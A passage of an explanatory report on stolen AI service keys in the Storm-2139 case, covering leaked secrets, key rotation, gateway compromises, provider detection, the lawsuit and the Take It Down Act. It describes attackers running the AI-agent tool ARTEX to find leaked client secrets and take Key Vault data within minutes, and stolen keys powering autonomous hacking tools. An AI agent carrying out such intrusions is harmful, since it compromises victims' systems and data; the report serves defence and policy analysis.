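The easiest measure is to keep keys out of published code. Microsoft already told customers to check their code for live keys, and software now does some of that checking. In 2024 GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, turned on push protection by default for public projects. This feature scans code as a developer uploads it and blocks the upload if it finds what looks like a key. GitHub says it has stopped millions of keys, passwords and similar credentials.

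Many still get through. Arghire (2026), in *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub*, reports more than 500,000 working credentials in public GitHub code, of which roughly 200,000 appeared after push protection became the default. A scanner recognises a key by its format, and keys from newer companies are much likelier to slip past, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). (GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets.)

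GitHub's scanner also can't check code stored elsewhere. The security company Intruder examined 3.5 million web servers and found 28,000 code repositories open to anyone, according to eSecurity Planet's *28,000 Exposed Git Repositories Found Leaking Credentials* (2026). The exposed credentials included working OpenAI keys.

### Replacing keys

Replacing keys regularly limits the damage from leaks nobody has noticed. If a customer changes its keys every 90 days, a key that leaks on a random day works for another 45 days on average. The known misuse in this case lasted less than eight weeks, so that schedule might have shortened it but not prevented it. The schedule would do more against old leaks, such as the about 300,000 working credentials in Arghire's report that had been public since before push protection became the default.

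Customers who do notice a leak sometimes delete the exposed key from their code without cancelling it. In autumn 2025, Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* examined more than 22,000 working secrets on two other code-sharing sites, GitLab and Bitbucket. Most developers who had tried to deal with a leak had overwritten the file, deleted the project or rewritten its history, all of which leave the key working for anyone who has a copy. Because the study covered only secrets that still worked, it left out developers who had cancelled theirs and can't show how common the mistake is.

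### Signing in without a key

Microsoft's other advice was to stop using keys for production work and sign in through Entra ID. Entra ID issues tokens that usually expire in little more than an hour, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. But a program has to prove its identity to get a token. If it uses a client secret, which works much like a password, a developer can leak that secret as easily as a key.

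Thieves now look for these secrets too. According to Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026), attackers searched GitHub for them with ARTEX, an open-source program in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. Companies normally order these trial attacks to find their own weaknesses.

In one intrusion, the agent found a client secret, signed in to Entra ID and began taking data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, a store for secrets, five minutes after starting its search, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian. Some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, and it corrected them in about 28 seconds. No schedule for replacing secrets is fast enough to stop an attack at that speed.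 *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that in one case the attackers also misused the victim's Azure AI services.

A customer whose software runs on Azure can avoid client secrets by using a managed identity. Azure then creates and replaces the credentials, so developers never handle anything they could publish by accident. This is harder to set up for software that runs outside Azure.

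### Making a stolen key less useful

Customers can also limit what a thief could do with a key. If an installation accepts requests only from the customer's own network, its key won't work from somebody else's proxy. A stolen key also reaches only the models already in its installation, so a customer can keep its image model in a separate installation with different keys from its text models, or not set up an image model at all.

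Spending limits would have helped less. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each team its own key with a cap on what it can spend. This would limit a thief who runs up large bills for text, but images cost so little that few companies would set a cap low enough to block them.

The advice on caps comes from an August 2026 report on attacks against AI gateways and related systems. A gateway is the legitimate counterpart to the proxy in this case. It sits between a company's software and one or more model providers, and may hold the keys for all of them. In one intrusion, attackers took provider keys from a gateway running LiteLLM software, copied records from its database and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

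In another case, the attackers altered RAGFlow, a system for searching and processing documents, to copy each new provider key when someone entered it. A customer who replaced a stolen key there would have given the attackers the new one, unless someone had cleaned the system first.

Microsoft tells customers to guard gateways as strictly as their most sensitive stores of secrets, to keep the administration pages off the open internet, and to replace keys after a break-in. Accepting requests only from the customer's network does not stop these attacks, because the attacker is already inside it.

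### What a provider can do

A provider can cancel a key without waiting for the customer. GitHub partners with hundreds of companies that issue keys, including OpenAI, Amazon and Google. When its scanner finds one of their keys in public code, GitHub can alert the issuer, which can then cancel it.

Cancelling a key also cuts off the customer's own software, which could be serious if, for example, a hospital depends on it. If the key is publicly visible, the interruption seems justified, since anyone may already have copied it. The decision is harder when the only evidence is unusual traffic.

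Still, unusual traffic can reveal a stolen key. If a customer has only ever summarised documents and suddenly requests hundreds of pictures, many of which the filters refuse, someone has probably stolen its key. The best clue may be the same server sending requests with several customers' keys, which no single customer can see. According to Jones, Microsoft's researchers saw something similar in the ARTEX campaign from 28 October 2026, when a single internet address used leaked credentials to sign in to the targets' systems. A shared server doesn't prove theft, because consultancies also send requests for several clients, and careful thieves can avoid detection this way by spreading their traffic over many addresses.

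The provider also sets the default authentication method, which was still the API key on most Azure services in February 2025, according to Microsoft's amended complaint. The default applies to every customer, including the many who never read Microsoft's advice to use Entra ID. Microsoft could leave keys switched off until a customer asks for them, or do this only for image models. Setup would take longer, which matters to a company that competes for developers, but that is a modest drawback compared with an investigation that took months.

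### Did the lawsuit stop the network?

Microsoft says that replacing the stolen keys ended their use three months before it sued. The suit therefore served mainly to keep the attackers from returning with new keys and to find out who they were.

Microsoft now says, in its list of operations against cybercrime, that its action against Storm-2139 "severed the group's revenue streams", but it does not say how much the group earned before or afterwards. It does give a measured result for another case in the list, saying that its action against Storm-1152, the alleged sellers of fraudulent accounts in Vietnam, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%.

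The claim about revenue could still be true. Some of the proxies allegedly reached other companies' AI services, so the network could have kept selling access to those services after Microsoft replaced its own customers' keys. Losing a website might have hurt those sales. But if the unverified tip was correct and the people Microsoft first sued sold nothing, there was little revenue to cut off.

Three days after the filings became public, security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, "Not sure this ...". He did not explain his doubt, and Microsoft had not yet named anyone.

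Two other cases in Microsoft's list led to arrests or prison. In September 2025, Microsoft obtained an order to seize 338 domains from RaccoonO365, a service that sold kits for imitating Microsoft's emails and sign-in pages. Customers had used the kits to steal at least 5,000 sets of credentials in 94 countries. Police made arrests in Nigeria that December. In November 2024, Microsoft obtained a similar order for 240 domains used by Fake ONNX, which also sold phishing kits. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced members of that group to two to three years in prison and fines of about $30,000.

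Both cases began much as this one did, with a civil suit and a seizure, so a company's lawsuit can be a first step towards prosecution. Police may have found the phishing cases easier to take up, since the victims had lost passwords and sometimes money. Storm-2139's alleged members are also scattered, and Iran is unlikely to grant an American request for help. But location can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft says other members are in the United States, Britain, Austria and Denmark. Time alone doesn't explain it either, since the Egyptian sentences came 15 months after the seizure, and almost two years have passed since Microsoft sued in this case.

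A civil judgment that Microsoft can't collect does little to deter someone abroad. Being identified may deter them more, judging by how quickly members of the network began blaming each other.

### Key theft since the lawsuit

It is hard to tell from the number of leaked secrets whether the suit deterred other thieves, because a lawsuit against thieves gives customers little reason to be more careful. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Part of the increase reflects a 43% rise in the number of public code changes, but the number of leaked AI secrets per change still rose by about 27%.

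Theft is harder to count. Security companies set up decoy AI systems and watch who attacks them. Zenity Labs' decoys drew thousands of attempts, and some attackers used the hijacked systems to run their own operations, according to Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026). Attackers made hundreds of attempts to exploit a serious flaw in LiteLLM on the day its developers fixed it. Wiz, another security company, saw attackers try to extract credentials from running AI systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. Decoys provide good evidence that attackers are looking for keys, but they don't show how often attackers succeed against real companies.

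Microsoft says identity and credential abuse made up 10% of the attack activity it observed against AI systems on Azure, compared with 52% for malicious links. The 10% figure may understate credential abuse, because a thief who uses a stolen key sparingly looks much like the customer.

Thieves also have new uses for stolen keys and faster ways to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that the security company Bitsight found stolen AI keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. The alleged users of Storm-2139 wanted images in 2024, but with a tool like this, criminals can search for more victims at the key owner's expense.

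GitGuardian has catalogued about 45 frameworks for attacks by AI agents, counting variants, according to Help Net Security. Only four include a dedicated scanner for secrets, since a capable agent can search code without one. The FBI has warned that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The supply of leaked keys is therefore growing and theft is getting faster, whatever effect the suit had on this network.

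### Image models outside Azure

Better security on Azure would not stop someone determined to make these pictures. That person could use a hosted service with weaker safeguards, or download an image model and run it on their own computer. A downloaded model needs no key that a company could revoke, and no company monitors the prompts. The user can remove the filters, and the pictures may carry no provenance metadata.

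People used stolen Azure keys, and some apparently paid for access, even though anyone could download an image model for free. They may have preferred DALL·E's pictures, or lacked the skill or hardware to run a model themselves. Losing access would have been a real obstacle for them, but it will matter less as downloadable models get better and easier to use.

### Remedies for the people depicted

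Microsoft's suit seeks no compensation for the people in the pictures. They need help that doesn't depend on which model someone used to make the images. *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, a 2024 Microsoft white paper, asks lawmakers to extend the laws on intimate images to AI-generated ones.

Congress did much of this in the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person could not tell from genuine ones. If the person depicted is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

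The Act makes it a crime to publish an image or threaten to, so someone who makes one and keeps it private does not break the law. It also doesn't cover pictures that are obviously artificial, or suggestive ones without nudity or a sexual act. Some of the images Microsoft describes may therefore fall outside it. Prosecutors can't apply it to anything the users published in 2024, before it became law.

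The Act's removal duty may be more useful to the people depicted. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' posts have had to let people request the removal of intimate images. They must take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. The person depicted doesn't have to know who made the picture or which model they used, and the duty should also cover a picture from 2024 that is still online.

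A website abroad may ignore a removal request, though, and an altered copy may need a new request. The Act also gives the person depicted no right to sue the maker or the website. People can only ask for the removal of pictures they know about, so Microsoft's decision to share information with the victims it had identified may have helped them more than the lawsuit did.
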